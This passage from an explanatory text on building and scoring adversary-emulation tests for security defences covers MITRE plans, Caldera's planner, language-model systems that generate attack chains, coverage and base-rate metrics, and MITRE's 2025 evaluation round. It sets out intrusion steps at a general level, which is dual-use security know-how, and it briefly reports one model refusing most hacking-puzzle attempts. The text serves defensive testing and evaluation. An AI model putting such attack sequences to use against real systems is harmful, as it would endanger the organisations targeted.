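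Finally, the team returns the range to its starting state. *CALDERA* (Miller, 2017), a security conference presentation, explains that MITRE's free emulation software of the same name stops the processes it started and removes the files it left behind. Restoring saved copies of the virtual machines is slower but removes traces that a cleanup routine misses. One sign of an incomplete reset is that a step in the second run succeeds even though the step it depends on failed, because a file or a login from the first run is still there. A learned detector that updates itself during use also needs resetting, since it may have learned to treat the first attack as normal activity.

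### Five steps of one public plan

ATT&CK Evaluations' *OilRig* (2022) shows how these decisions get mixed together. OilRig's operations match the aims of the Iranian government. In the scenario, the group gets into an administrator's workstation, moves to a mail server and steals confidential data from a database server. ATT&CK Evaluations says it adapted the scenario to the tools and resources it had.

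In the table, "reported" marks what public sources attribute to the group, "inferred" marks what the designers probably deduced to connect the reports, and "invented" marks details they supplied to make the scenario run. The plan doesn't sort its steps this way, so the labels are an interpretation. The evidence column describes what a tester would normally expect to find.

| Step | Expected evidence | Reported | Inferred | Invented |
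|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A user opens a Word document from a phishing email, and its macros install a backdoor called SideTwist | The email; Word writing an unusual program file to disk | Phishing; use of SideTwist | An administrator as the first victim | The user, "Gosta", and the workstation |
| 2. A scheduled task keeps starting SideTwist | A new task; repeated web requests from an unfamiliar program | SideTwist's ability to persist | The task's place in the order | A permanent login session for Gosta |
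| 3. The attacker moves to the mail server with a web shell, TwoFace | A new script in a web folder; the web service starting command-line programs | Use of TwoFace to move between machines | Its use in the same intrusion as SideTwist | The server and its weaknesses |
| 4. The attacker uses a database administrator's password hash to reach the database server | A login from the mail server with an account that doesn't usually work from there | The group's use of public tools | The route from mail to database | An administrator whose hash is within reach |
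| 5. A second backdoor, RDAT, sends database backups out through the mail system | A program reading backup files; large outgoing messages from an unusual machine | Use of RDAT to collect and remove data | Database backups as the final target | The data and the receiving mailbox |

ATT&CK Evaluations dates OilRig's use of the tools TwoFace and RDAT to 2017 or earlier, and SideTwist to 2021 or earlier. These are the earliest known dates, so the group may well have used all three together, but the dates alone don't establish that.

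ATT&CK Evaluations' *Scenario Overview* tells operators to presume that Gosta is logged in whenever SideTwist has to run, because the scheduled task depends on it. The login session comes from a machine outside the scenario. This invented session matters because a real intruder would lose contact when Gosta went home and would have to wait until morning or find another way to stay in. The overview also leaves out the background activity that the evaluation team generated during the test week, so a team that follows the document gets a quieter network than the vendors faced.

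Even the first step can be turned into different tests. ATT&CK Evaluations' *Operations Flow* has Gosta download and open a document received from a phishing email. Red Canary, a security company that wrote up the attack from the defender's side, classifies this as a phishing link. A team working only from the flow might attach the document to the email instead, which would let an attachment filter inspect a document it could not have inspected in the original.

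If two teams start from a profile with 20 techniques and find three reasonable procedures for each, they have 3²⁰ combinations to choose from, or about 3.5 billion, before choosing an order, a pace or a network. Most of the combinations would be similar, but a detection rule can depend on exactly the details in which they differ.

A trial of Bounty Hunter, an automated planner that works inside Caldera, gives a rough idea of how much tests of the same group can differ. Bounty Hunter's *Emulating an APT29 Campaign* describes how its developers gave the planner every Caldera action in no particular order, including actions from the second APT29 scenario. The planner guessed a password to get into a workstation, gained higher privileges and finally forged a Windows login ticket that gave it control of the whole network. MITRE's first APT29 scenario, by contrast, begins with a user clicking on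 a malicious file. The planner had many actions besides APT29's, so this isn't a clean comparison of two readings of one profile, but a report that labelled both tests "APT29" would still hide a large difference between them.

### Plans, planners and single tests

The Center's library has full plans for eleven groups, each with a summary of the intelligence behind it. ATT&CK Evaluations describes its own plans as containing step-by-step procedures in two formats, one for people and one for software. People wrote these plans by hand, so the steps connect well and a reader can trace them to reports. However, there are few of them. Wang and colleagues count 17 attack chains for 15 groups in eight years of MITRE's evaluations. A fixed plan also goes out of date along with the reports it draws on.

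Atomic Red Team, which Red Canary started, takes the opposite approach. Each of its small tests carries out one technique, and Wang and colleagues count 1,568 of them covering 309 techniques and sub-techniques. A defender can check in minutes whether a new rule detects a scheduled task. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introducing the all-new Adversary Emulation Plan Library* explains that the Center adapted the format for its own plans because it was convenient, and added the intelligence behind each step. The collection can't connect the tests to one another, and some of its labels are misleading. Wang and colleagues found tests labelled as movement to another machine that neither copied a file to a second machine nor ran anything there.

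Caldera sits between the two. A small program on each test machine carries out actions sent by Caldera's server, and a planner can choose the next action automatically. Miller, Alford and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automated Adversary Emulation* why this choice is hard. An attempt to exploit a weakness either works or fails, and a planner can prepare for both outcomes. Stealing stored credentials may yield nothing, passwords that can be used immediately, or passwords for accounts not yet discovered. The planner can't list these outcomes in advance because it has no complete list of accounts, a problem Miller and colleagues call unbounded uncertainty.

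Their solution is to plan only to act once. Caldera finds the actions whose preconditions hold, builds possible plans from them, scores the plans, carries out the first action of the best one, looks at the result and starts again. The score of a plan with actions a₁ to aₙ is

S = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n

where R is the value the tester gives each action. Later actions count for less. Suppose that encrypting a machine's files is worth 6 and moving to another machine is worth 2. Encrypting first scores 6 + 2/2 = 7, and moving first scores 2 + 6/2 = 5, so the planner encrypts straight away. A patient ransomware group would rather spread to every machine and then encrypt them all together. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the planner doesn't behave like this without a good deal of manual adjustment.

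They also report that the planner achieved full compromise of their laboratory networks, but they hadn't run rigorous trials of it, and the number of possible plans grows very fast with the size of the network. Their model assumes that only the attacker changes the network and that the attacker never loses anything it gains. These assumptions matter little in a test of detection. But if an AI defender resets a stolen password, such a planner could keep relying on the old one.

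Caldera also comes with ready-made sequences, but their steps are weakly connected. Wang and colleagues measured the share of steps that ran through access established by earlier steps. In MITRE's hand-written evaluation chains it was 94.4 per cent. In Caldera's sequences it was zero, because the tester installs the Caldera program beforehand, so the test doesn't cover how the intruder got in.

### Having language models build the test

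Manual emulation takes time and expertise and is hard to reproduce (*Bounty Hunter*, 2025), so researchers have tried to generate tests from reports. AURORA combines a language model with an older kind of planning software. The model reads the documentation of attack tools and picks each action's preconditions and effects from a fixed list. If nothing on the list fits, AURORA discards the action. Five tools yielded 5,555 actions. The model also extracts techniques from a threat report. The planner then searches stage by stage for a chain of actions that works on the given machines, preferring actions that match the report.

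Wang and colleagues compared the model's choices for 150 actions with their own. The model got the preconditions exactly right for 93 per cent and the effects for 86 per cent. They then generated chains from 250 reports. All 250 ran something on a second machine, and 59 per cent did damage such as deleting files or stopping services.

An attack chain can run without closely following the report it was built from. For 50 reports, the researchers built one chain with the report's guidance and one without it. The guided chains contained 17.0 of the report's techniques on average, and the unguided chains contained 13.0. About three quarters of the match therefore came from techniques that a generic attack includes anyway, which fits the earlier finding that groups share many techniques. In another test, a red team supplied three known steps of Silver Fox, a recently active group, and AURORA added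 nine more to make a complete attack. The resulting attack runs and is useful for testing a defence against those three steps in context, but most of its steps did not come from Silver Fox's record.

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write the commands as well. A model first turns a report into a list of goals that don't depend on any particular network. It then combines the goals with a description of the test network to produce ordered commands, which Caldera runs. When commands fail, the system sorts the errors into types and prompts the model for corrections, up to three times.

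Researchers tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 11 long reports by South Korea's internet security agency, running each model five times on each report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the most faithful results. Its tests had 27 steps on average, of which 69.6 per cent ran at the first attempt and 84.2 per cent after corrections. About 74 per cent of the techniques in its tests appeared in the report (precision), but the tests covered only 52 per cent of the report's techniques (recall). Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher final success rate, 87.9 per cent, but its tests were half as long, so a high success rate can mean that a model attempted less.

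Of Claude's 476 failed steps, just over half were malformed commands, and a quarter came from missing privileges or from earlier steps that had failed. The system repaired a third of all failures. Among the four repairable types, it had the most success with missing files and addresses, fixing 61 per cent, and the least with commands that timed out, fixing 15 per cent. Some techniques were also lost because the model merged them into neighbouring steps. For example, it combined gathering files with compressing them, so a defence would have had one event to detect where the report described two.

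The success rates need careful interpretation. They don't measure whether the tests can get past a defence, because Choi and colleagues switched off Windows Defender and other security software to judge the tests alone. An operator also wrote the description of the network, and the published example includes a working login, the tools on the attacker's server and the location of the files to steal. The instructions to the model allow a harmless stand-in, such as printing a message, where a real command is impossible. A stand-in that runs without error could count as a success while leaving none of the expected telemetry, and the paper doesn't give the number of stand-ins. Repairs can change the evidence too. Some replaced a protected folder with one that any user can write to, and others swapped one tool for another, so the repaired step works but may no longer resemble the reported behaviour.

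Choi and colleagues also compared their system with AURORA on ten shorter reports that AURORA's developers had used. Their tests covered 35 per cent of the reports' techniques, against 24 per cent for AURORA's. Precision was 27 per cent for their system and 28 per cent for AURORA, so almost three quarters of the techniques in both systems' tests were absent from the source reports. Some of these will be necessary links that the report didn't number, but a test with that many additions is only loosely a test of the reported attacker. Choi and colleagues' system also did much worse on these reports than on the Korean ones, which were five and a half times longer and much more detailed.

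Their system ran 65 per cent of its steps successfully, up from 33 per cent before corrections, compared with 61 per cent for AURORA. AURORA does better on the first attempt because it picks from a library of existing commands. Choi and colleagues write that AURORA moves on to the next step after a failure, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as discarding the failed action and planning that stage again. The comparison used AURORA's published chains, so it doesn't test any replanning.

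The new system took a little over three minutes to write and correct a test, at a cost of 35 cents on average. Choi and colleagues compare this with the roughly five months between published scenarios in MITRE's evaluations. That interval reflects how often MITRE publishes, not how long its staff work on a plan. The 35 cents also excludes the time of the operator who prepares the network and of anyone who checks the finished steps against the report.

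## Deciding what to score

At the end of a run the tester knows what the attacker did and has a record of what the defence detected, reported and blocked. A score reduces all this to one or two numbers, and two reasonable scores can put the same products in opposite order. Most testers start with technique coverage, the share of the techniques used in a test that the defence detected. If T is the set of techniques the attacker used and D is the set the defence detected, then

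technique coverage = |D ∩ T| / |T|

where the bars count the members of a set and D ∩ T contains the techniques that are in both.

Coverage is easy to calculate and explain, and ATT&CK supplies the list of techniques. Vendors also use "coverage" for a weaker measure, the share of all ATT&CK techniques for which a product has at least one detection rule. They can calculate this catalogue coverage without running an attack.

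### How coverage misleads

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of catalogue coverage. It examines 2,251 detection rules for laptops and servers, each with at least one ATT&CK label, from three commercial products as they stood in October 2022. Of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK's Enterprise domain, Carbon Black's rules covered 55 per cent, Splunk's 52 per cent and Elastic's 48 per cent.

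About half of this coverage came from rules whose alerts analysts would probably never get round to investigating. When the researchers kept only the rules that each vendor rated as high risk, coverage fell to 25 per cent for Splunk and 26 per cent for Elastic. Carbon Black had no risk ratings. No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and concluded that 21 could not be detected effectively, often because any rule would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 targeted systems other than the laptops and servers these products monitor. A vendor aiming for 100 per cent coverage would therefore have to write rules that make its product worse.

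A detection rule usually looks for one procedure or a few, but the product gets credit for the whole technique. Suppose a test includes five ways of stealing browser passwords and a defence catches one of them. Its coverage of that technique counts as complete, although it missed the other four. Testers can instead report procedure coverage, the share of the tested procedures that the defence detected, which here would be 20 per cent. This is more informative, but it applies only to the procedures the tester thought of.

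Coverage also gives every technique the same weight, so a defence loses as much for missing a list of accounts as for missing the theft of the data. A tester can give each technique a weight wᵢ and calculate

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where dᵢ is 1 if the defence detected technique i and 0 if it didn't. Somebody then has to justify the weights, and vendors will naturally prefer those that suit their products.

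Catalogue coverage can also stay the same while a defence gets weaker. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, an instruction not to alert in some harmless circumstance. The rule keeps its technique label but catches less. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) followed this through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many products can use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years later. The counts are approximate because an automatic test identified these changes, and about 17 per cent of those it flagged in a hand-checked sample were something else.

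Each exclusion may be sensible, but some are easy to abuse. An intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64 per cent of the exclusions based on a file's location or name. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one for its technique, as was the case for 84 of the 329 techniques in the collection. A product with such a rule still counts as covering the technique, however many exclusions the rule has.

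### One event, several labels

Products also disagree about which technique an event belongs to. Virkud and colleagues searched the three commercial rule sets for names of malware, software weaknesses, campaigns and groups, and found 37 threats that at least two products mentioned. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. Only one threat had the same labels across products. Overall, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5 per cent. Their rules for the criminal group FIN7 covered 14 techniques, none of which appeared in more than one product.

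Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two rules that mention FIN7 may look for different parts of its attacks. The researchers therefore also compared individual rules that would react to the same event. Elastic and Splunk have nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a standard tool that looks up domain names. Elastic labels the behaviour as an intruder controlling the machine, while Splunk labels it as an intruder sending data out. Both labels are reasonable, but they would lead analysts to different conclusions about the same event.

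Labels can be inconsistent within one product too. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware. Every event that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, but only the broader rule had a credential-theft label. Nobody checks Sigma's labels against what its rules match, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found a Sigma rule about failed access to a Windows service database that was labelled as the discovery of open application windows.

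A member of MITRE's staff told Virkud and colleagues that this variety in labels might not be a problem and could even be useful. That is fair for an experienced analyst who reads the alert as well as its label. But a program that marks answers by comparing technique numbers would fail an AI investigator that described the name-lookup event correctly but chose Splunk's label when the answer key had Elastic's. Testers can reduce such errors by agreeing on all acceptable labels for each action before the run. They can also score whether the defence identified the action and treat the label as a minor detail.

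### Stage, time and evidence

Coverage also combines several things that can each go wrong. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends first measuring what share of the attacker's behaviour appears in telemetry, then what share of that the defence detects. It also recommends separating detection, alerting and response, because a product can detect something without any analyst learning of it. ATT&CK Evaluations grades detections by how much information they give the analyst.

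Testers can measure response by how far the attacker got:

attack progress = actions completed before containment / actions planned

A low value is good for the defence. Because ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, "stage" here means a position in the test's own plan. A live attacker doesn't follow such a plan, so testers have to choose milestones, such as control of one machine or of the whole network, and their choice can decide which side is judged to have won. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers against AI defenders. They counted a run as a compromise if the attacker gained control of at least three machines or of the domain, the system that manages all the network's accounts, and as defended if the attacker controlled at most one machine. Neither definition covers a run in which the attacker controls only two machines. When one attacker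 took two firewalls and nothing else, the researchers recorded a compromise. When another took two machines after the defender's session had ended, they recorded a marginal defence.

Time to detection is the time from the attacker's first action to the defence's first alert or response. Security teams like this measure because a fast alert leaves more time to act, but the alert helps only if someone uses that time. Balassone and colleagues found that time to detection predicted outcomes poorly. The fastest detection in their 20 runs came after about 8 minutes, and the attacker still took all 12 machines in that run. Time to containment, which runs from the attacker's first action until the attacker can do no more, is closer to what the organisation cares about.

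Seven of the 20 runs had no detection time, because the defender never noticed the attacker or the session ended without a proper contest. If testers average detection times over only the attacks that a defence detected, a product that catches two obvious attacks out of ten in one minute each looks better than a product that catches all ten in twenty minutes each. A safer measure is the share of attacks detected within fixed time limits, such as ten minutes, an hour and a day.

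The main question for an AI investigator is whether evidence supports its report. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by a different team from AURORA's, sets out in advance which combinations of log records are enough to establish each of the attacker's actions. For example, one record may show that a file appeared and identify its creator only by a process number, while another links that number to a program. Both records are needed to show which program made the file. With complete telemetry, 70 per cent of the actions that the logs could establish needed at least two records, and 63 per cent could be established in more than one way.

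The benchmark then counts actions at four points. N is the number of actions the attacker took, and R is the number for which the available logs contain sufficient evidence. O is the number for which the investigator's searches returned sufficient evidence, and K is the number for which its report cites sufficient evidence. So

K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O)

A low R/N means that the organisation needs better logs. A low O/R means that the investigator searched badly, and a low K/O means that it had the evidence but left it out of the report. The benchmark's main score is K/R, which doesn't penalise an investigator for gaps in the logs. Eleven models averaged 25 per cent on it. People have to find the sufficient combinations of records beforehand, so an investigator that proves an action from a combination they missed gets no credit for it.

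### One intrusion, two defences

The following invented intrusion has ten actions, each using a different technique. Defence A raises an alert one minute after most of them, but the alerts are low priority, so nobody responds. Defence B detects far fewer of the actions but can isolate machines.

| Time | Attacker's action | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A user opens a malicious attachment | Alert | Nothing |
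| 0:10 | The installed program contacts the attacker's server | Alert | Nothing |
| 0:20 | A scheduled task keeps the program running | Alert | Nothing |
| 1:00 | The attacker lists user accounts | Alert | Alert at 1:10 |
| 1:30 | The attacker steals saved browser passwords | Nothing | Alert at 1:32; machine isolated at 1:40 |
| 2:00 | The attacker logs in to a file server | Nothing | Attack already over |
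| 2:30 | The attacker searches shared folders | Alert | – |
| 3:00 | The attacker gathers files in one place | Alert | – |
| 3:10 | The attacker compresses them | Alert | – |
| 3:30 | The attacker sends the archive out | Alert | – |

Suppose each defence also has an AI investigator. A's investigator finds enough evidence for eight actions and cites it for seven. B's investigator can gather less evidence because isolating the machine cut off the live searches it needed. It finds enough for three of the five actions that took place and cites it for two. In both cases, the logs contained enough evidence to establish every action.

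| Measure | Defence A | Defence B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique coverage, all ten planned actions | 80% | 20% | A |
| Technique coverage, actions that took place | 80% | 40% | A |
| Time to detection | 1 minute | 70 minutes | A |
| Time to containment | Never | 100 minutes | B |
| Attack progress | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | B |
| Evidence in the report (K/N) | 7/10 = 70% | 2/5 = 40% | A |

Defence B stopped the files from being stolen, but this lowers its coverage score because it had no chance to detect the five actions it prevented. Excluding those actions is fairer, but A still scores higher. A does provide better evidence. Its owner can reconstruct most of the attack, while B's owner may not know how the intruder got in and could face the same attachment a week later. For most organisations B would be the better defence here, but a company that already has a team ready to act on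 alerts might reasonably choose A and raise the priority of its alerts.

### When almost nothing is an attack

The ten-action example leaves out ordinary network activity, which also sets off alerts. Analysts would see A's eight alerts among these, so their value depends on the base rate, the share of all events or alerts that come from a real attack. In APTInvestBench, attack records make up less than 0.07 per cent of 16.4 million log records.

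Take one million records, of which 0.07 per cent, or 700, belong to an attack. Assume a detector that catches 90 per cent of attack records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It raises 630 true alerts. It also raises 9,993 false ones, which is 1 per cent of the 999,300 harmless records. Only 630 of its 10,623 alerts are right, or about 6 per cent. In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of attack records that the detector catches and f the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags, then

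share of alerts that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Catching every attack record would raise the share of alerts that are right only from 5.9 to 6.5 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps far more. Half of the alerts would be right if the detector wrongly flagged 0.063 per cent of harmless records instead of 1 per cent. Accuracy, the share of records classified correctly, is useless here because a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.93 per cent accurate.

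An analyst who picked these alerts at random would have to check about 17 to find a true one, which is tedious but possible. However, all 630 true alerts come from a single attack that left 700 records. If a more careful intruder left only seven, the same detector would raise about six true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,600 would be true.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's network, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of these, or between two and 13 a day, came from real attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly matched the behaviour the rule was designed to detect, but that behaviour had a legitimate business reason. Whether such alerts count as false can greatly change a product's score.

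A test that replays only the attack can't measure false alerts, because the data contains no harmless records to trigger them. Every alert counts as correct, so the detector that raises the most alerts scores best. Testers need realistic background activity, and they should publish the base rate with the results.

### Scoring an imitation

A test that claims to imitate a particular group also needs a score for the attacker. Let A be the set of techniques the attacker used and G the group's profile. Then

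profile precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|
profile recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

Precision is the share of the attacker's techniques that are in the group's profile, and recall is the share of the profile that the attacker used. Balassone and colleagues had the same AI model imitate five groups. The model used 41 techniques when imitating APT29, and 33 of them were in the group's profile, a precision of 80 per cent. Precision for the other four groups ranged from 55 per cent for Lazarus Group to 71 per cent for APT28.

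An attacker that does very little can still have high precision. If it scans a network, guesses some passwords and gives up, and both techniques are in the profile, its precision is 100 per cent. Its recall would be low, but recall also depends on how far the attacker got and on what the network contains. An attacker can't use a group's phone malware on a network without phones, so the researchers removed such techniques from the profiles. Even so, when the defence stopped the attacker at the edge of the network, the attacker used only 4 to 8 per cent of the techniques left in the profile.

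Neither measure shows whether the attacker resembled the assigned group more than any other. Saha and colleagues found that many techniques appear in dozens of profiles, so any competent intruder will match a long profile fairly well. The tables in *Synthetic APTs* show that the attacker tried common passwords on many accounts, exploited a public-facing application, added a login key, reused a stolen password hash and connected through Windows file shares in all three of its roles, APT28, APT29 and APT41. All five actions appear in all three groups' profiles, so they would score equally well against any of them.

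The remedy is a wrong-profile control, in which testers score the same run against the profiles of groups that the attacker was not imitating. Suppose an attacker playing APT29 has a precision of 80 per cent against APT29's profile. If it scores 75 per cent against APT28's, it looks like a generic intruder. If it scores 35 per cent against APT28's and about the same against the others, the imitation has some substance. One simple summary is

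margin = precision against the assigned group − highest precision against any other group

Balassone and colleagues report no such comparison in their main results. They conclude that the imitations were good enough to pass for the real groups, but also write that the attackers' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". We can't tell from a precision of 55 to 80 per cent which description is right. The control would help by showing how much of that precision any attacker would get.

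The control is sensitive to the length of the profiles. Lazarus Group's is so long that many attackers will match it by chance, while a group with seven techniques will almost never score highest. Adding the techniques of a group's software to its profile, as Balassone and colleagues did, makes this worse. Testers should compare profiles of similar length, or work out how well randomly chosen techniques would score against each one. They should also run the attacker with no assigned group, since being told to imitate a group may not change what it does. Whoever labels the attacker's actions should not know which group it was imitating, because they could easily label borderline actions to fit the expected profile.

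Combinations of techniques may distinguish groups better than single techniques do. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) looked at pairs and larger combinations that five attackers, including APT28 and the Russian group Turla, used more often than chance would predict. Of 590 such combinations, 445 were each used by only one attacker. An imitation that reproduced APT28's combinations would therefore be more convincing than one that only used the right techniques. But sparse reporting can make combinations look unique, just as it makes profiles look different.

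### What a finding costs

An AI investigator costs money for every search and every page of reasoning, so two investigators with the same score may differ greatly in value. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, propose scoring security agents by what they achieve for a given budget. For a budget x, the score is

success at budget x = tasks solved at a cost of at most x / all tasks

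They also divide the total cost by the number of tasks solved or points earned. They tested models on two sets of tasks. Cybench has 39 hacking puzzles in a sandbox, and the other set has 31 questions about two recorded attacks from Splunk's *Boss of the SOC*, a competition for defenders. The table shows seven of the models, which come from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and DeepSeek. They ran each of the seven on every task three times, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

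| Model | Puzzles solved | Cost per solved puzzle | Investigation points | Cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | $1.31 | 83.7% | $3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | $1.43 | 92.1% | $3.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 91.4% | $4.70 |
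| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | – | 88.4% | $3.52 |

Ranking the investigators by cost changes most of the order. Claude Opus 4.8 stays first, but GPT-5.6 Luna moves from fifth to second, GPT-5.6 Sol drops from third to fifth, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, last on points, overtakes GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 solved the most hacking puzzles but came sixth of these seven models on investigation points, so a hacking score is a poor guide to choosing a defender.

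Cost per success can mislead when taken alone. Sol has the lowest cost per solved puzzle because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and refusing costs almost nothing. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2 per cent of the puzzles, but its investigation score fell to 78.8 per cent. The researchers don't attribute the whole change to verification, since other things may have changed between the runs. A published score should therefore include the date and the account's status as well as the model's name.

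Kassianik and colleagues also replayed the finished runs of four models as if the limit had been 80 cents. On the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 74.4 per cent in an earlier run to 55.6 per cent, while GPT-5.5 lost less than three points. On the investigations, Opus lost less than three points and GPT-5.5 about seven. The four models ranked in the same order on both sets of tasks, though the gaps between them changed. The models hadn't been told of any limit, and a model that had been might spend differently.

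The dollar figures seem to divide the bill for all three attempts by the average number of successes in one. DeepSeek v4 Pro, another of the models tested, had a limit of 75 cents per attempt at a puzzle, but its bill comes to about $1.70 per puzzle, which is possible only if it covers all three attempts. A single success therefore costs about a third of the amount in the table, although this doesn't affect the ranking. The figures also leave out the cost of running Splunk and the time analysts spend checking the answers. The competition is old and public, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone, without any logs, so part of its efficiency may come from answers in its training data.

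Cost per investigation is more useful when testers combine it with the base rate. Each attempt at a question cost about 31 cents with Opus. If investigating one alert cost the same, investigating all 10,623 alerts in the earlier example would cost about $3,300, or a little over $5 for each true alert. If a person paid $60 an hour then spent ten minutes checking each report, that would add $10 per alert, or more than $100,000 in all. At that price, an investigator that could reliably dismiss false alerts without a human check would cost far less overall, even if it cost more per investigation.

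## Testing commercial security products against emulated groups

The percentage scores that security vendors advertise often come from MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE follows an emulation plan for a particular group to attack a network that the products monitor. Most of the products are endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which record and analyse activity on laptops and servers, or broader versions (XDR) that also cover email, user accounts and cloud services. MITRE started with APT3 in 2018 and published its seventh round on office networks in December 2025.

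### How a round runs

Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that before a round MITRE's staff build the attack and the victim network, decide what a product should be able to detect, and look for ways to reduce false alarms. *EDR und XDR*, in the German magazine IT-Administrator, calls the evaluation an open-book test because MITRE names the group months ahead and vendors configure their products for it. MITRE seems to have revealed a little less in 2025. Three months before the results, Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) described the groups only as a financially motivated criminal collective that exploits cloud services and a Chinese-aligned espionage group. A vendor could probably guess who the criminals were, but many Chinese groups would fit the other description. Vendors also receive a document that sets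 out the scope of the test, but Lex Crumpton, the programme's technical lead, says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors don't know which techniques MITRE will choose from it.

MITRE spends several days on each vendor. In the 2024 round, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE ran the detection tests first. The vendor then had a day to change its configuration, for instance by adding detection rules or collecting more telemetry. MITRE repeated parts of the attack and then ran the protection tests.

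During the detection runs, the products are allowed to raise alerts but not to block anything, because a product that stopped the attack at the second step would never be tested on the rest of it. ESET, a vendor that took part in 2024, points out that its product would have blocked that year's ransomware immediately. In the invented intrusion from the previous section, Defence B would lose its main advantage under this rule, because it could not isolate machines.

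MITRE divides the attack into steps, each covering one stage, and divides the steps into sub-steps, which are single actions. It then puts the product's response to each sub-step into one of five categories. This table shows invented alerts for an attacker reading the browser's password file.

| Category | What the product did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Raised an alert that identifies the technique and gives the context | "An unknown program took saved passwords from the browser" |
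| Tactic | Raised an alert that identifies only the attacker's aim | "An unknown program is trying to obtain credentials" |
| General | Raised an alert without tactic or technique | "Suspicious program" |
| None | Raised no alert, although the action succeeded | – |
| Not assessed | Wasn't tested, for instance because the product doesn't run on that platform | – |

Analytic coverage is the number of sub-steps with a Technique, Tactic or General alert. MITRE publishes the results for every sub-step, marks detections that appeared only after a configuration change, and leaves readers to judge the results. "There are no scores, rankings, or ratings," according to MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations*, an older page from the MITRE foundation that used to run the tests.

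### The December 2025 round

MITRE (2025) released the results on 10 December for 11 vendors: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. The round was the first to include an attack on cloud services and the first to include the tactic Reconnaissance, in which an attacker gathers information for the attack. It emulated Scattered Spider, a criminal collective known for tricking staff into giving up access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. Scattered Spider isn't an APT by the older definitions, but it chooses its targets and adapts.

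The Scattered Spider scenario had 7 steps and 62 sub-steps. A phishing email sent an employee to a fake login page, where the attacker captured a valid session. The attacker used the session to register a device, look around the office network and move into the company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The attacker then created an administrator account there, collected stored secrets and copied files to its own AWS account. The Mustang Panda scenario had 9 steps and 28 sub-steps on Windows machines, and included two separate intrusions with different malware.

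IT-Administrator recounted the raw data, including only Technique and Tactic alerts that appeared without a configuration change. Three products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 sub-steps, the median product detected 33, and the weakest detected 10. The Scattered Spider cloud attack was much harder to detect, with a median of 21 out of 62 sub-steps (34 per cent), against 19 out of 28 (68 per cent) for Mustang Panda. One product detected 23 of the Mustang Panda sub-steps and none of the Scattered Spider ones, so its overall result of 26 per cent does not reflect its performance on either attack.

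In the protection tests, products could block the attack. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes seven, including tests of credential theft, malware and a compromise of AWS. They were meant to show how early a product stopped the attacker, for instance before or after the theft of credentials. MITRE dropped one of the seven, in which an attacker tampered with the trust settings of a login service, because it was too hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration, a problem defenders still face.

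It is harder to establish how closely the scenarios resembled the real groups. Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) compares them with published incidents and finds the resemblance strong, with exceptions. The "on-premises" Windows machines ran in the same AWS organisation as the cloud servers, so the attacker could send commands to them from AWS, which wouldn't work in most companies. In the Mustang Panda scenario, the attacker went directly from the first employee's machine to the server that controls the network's accounts, without stealing further credentials, which Sophos calls atypical. The attacker also stole data using ordinary file-compression and transfer programs, although the group's malware has its own functions for this, which would probably be harder to detect.

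Sophos also found that much of the Mustang Panda attack followed a report by Trend Micro, one of the 11 vendors, on one of the group's malware families. A company that has analysed an attack in detail has probably written rules for it, regardless of the test. This gives some participants an advantage, but it is hard to avoid when a test depends on public reports and security vendors write most of them.

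### How a product reaches 100 per cent

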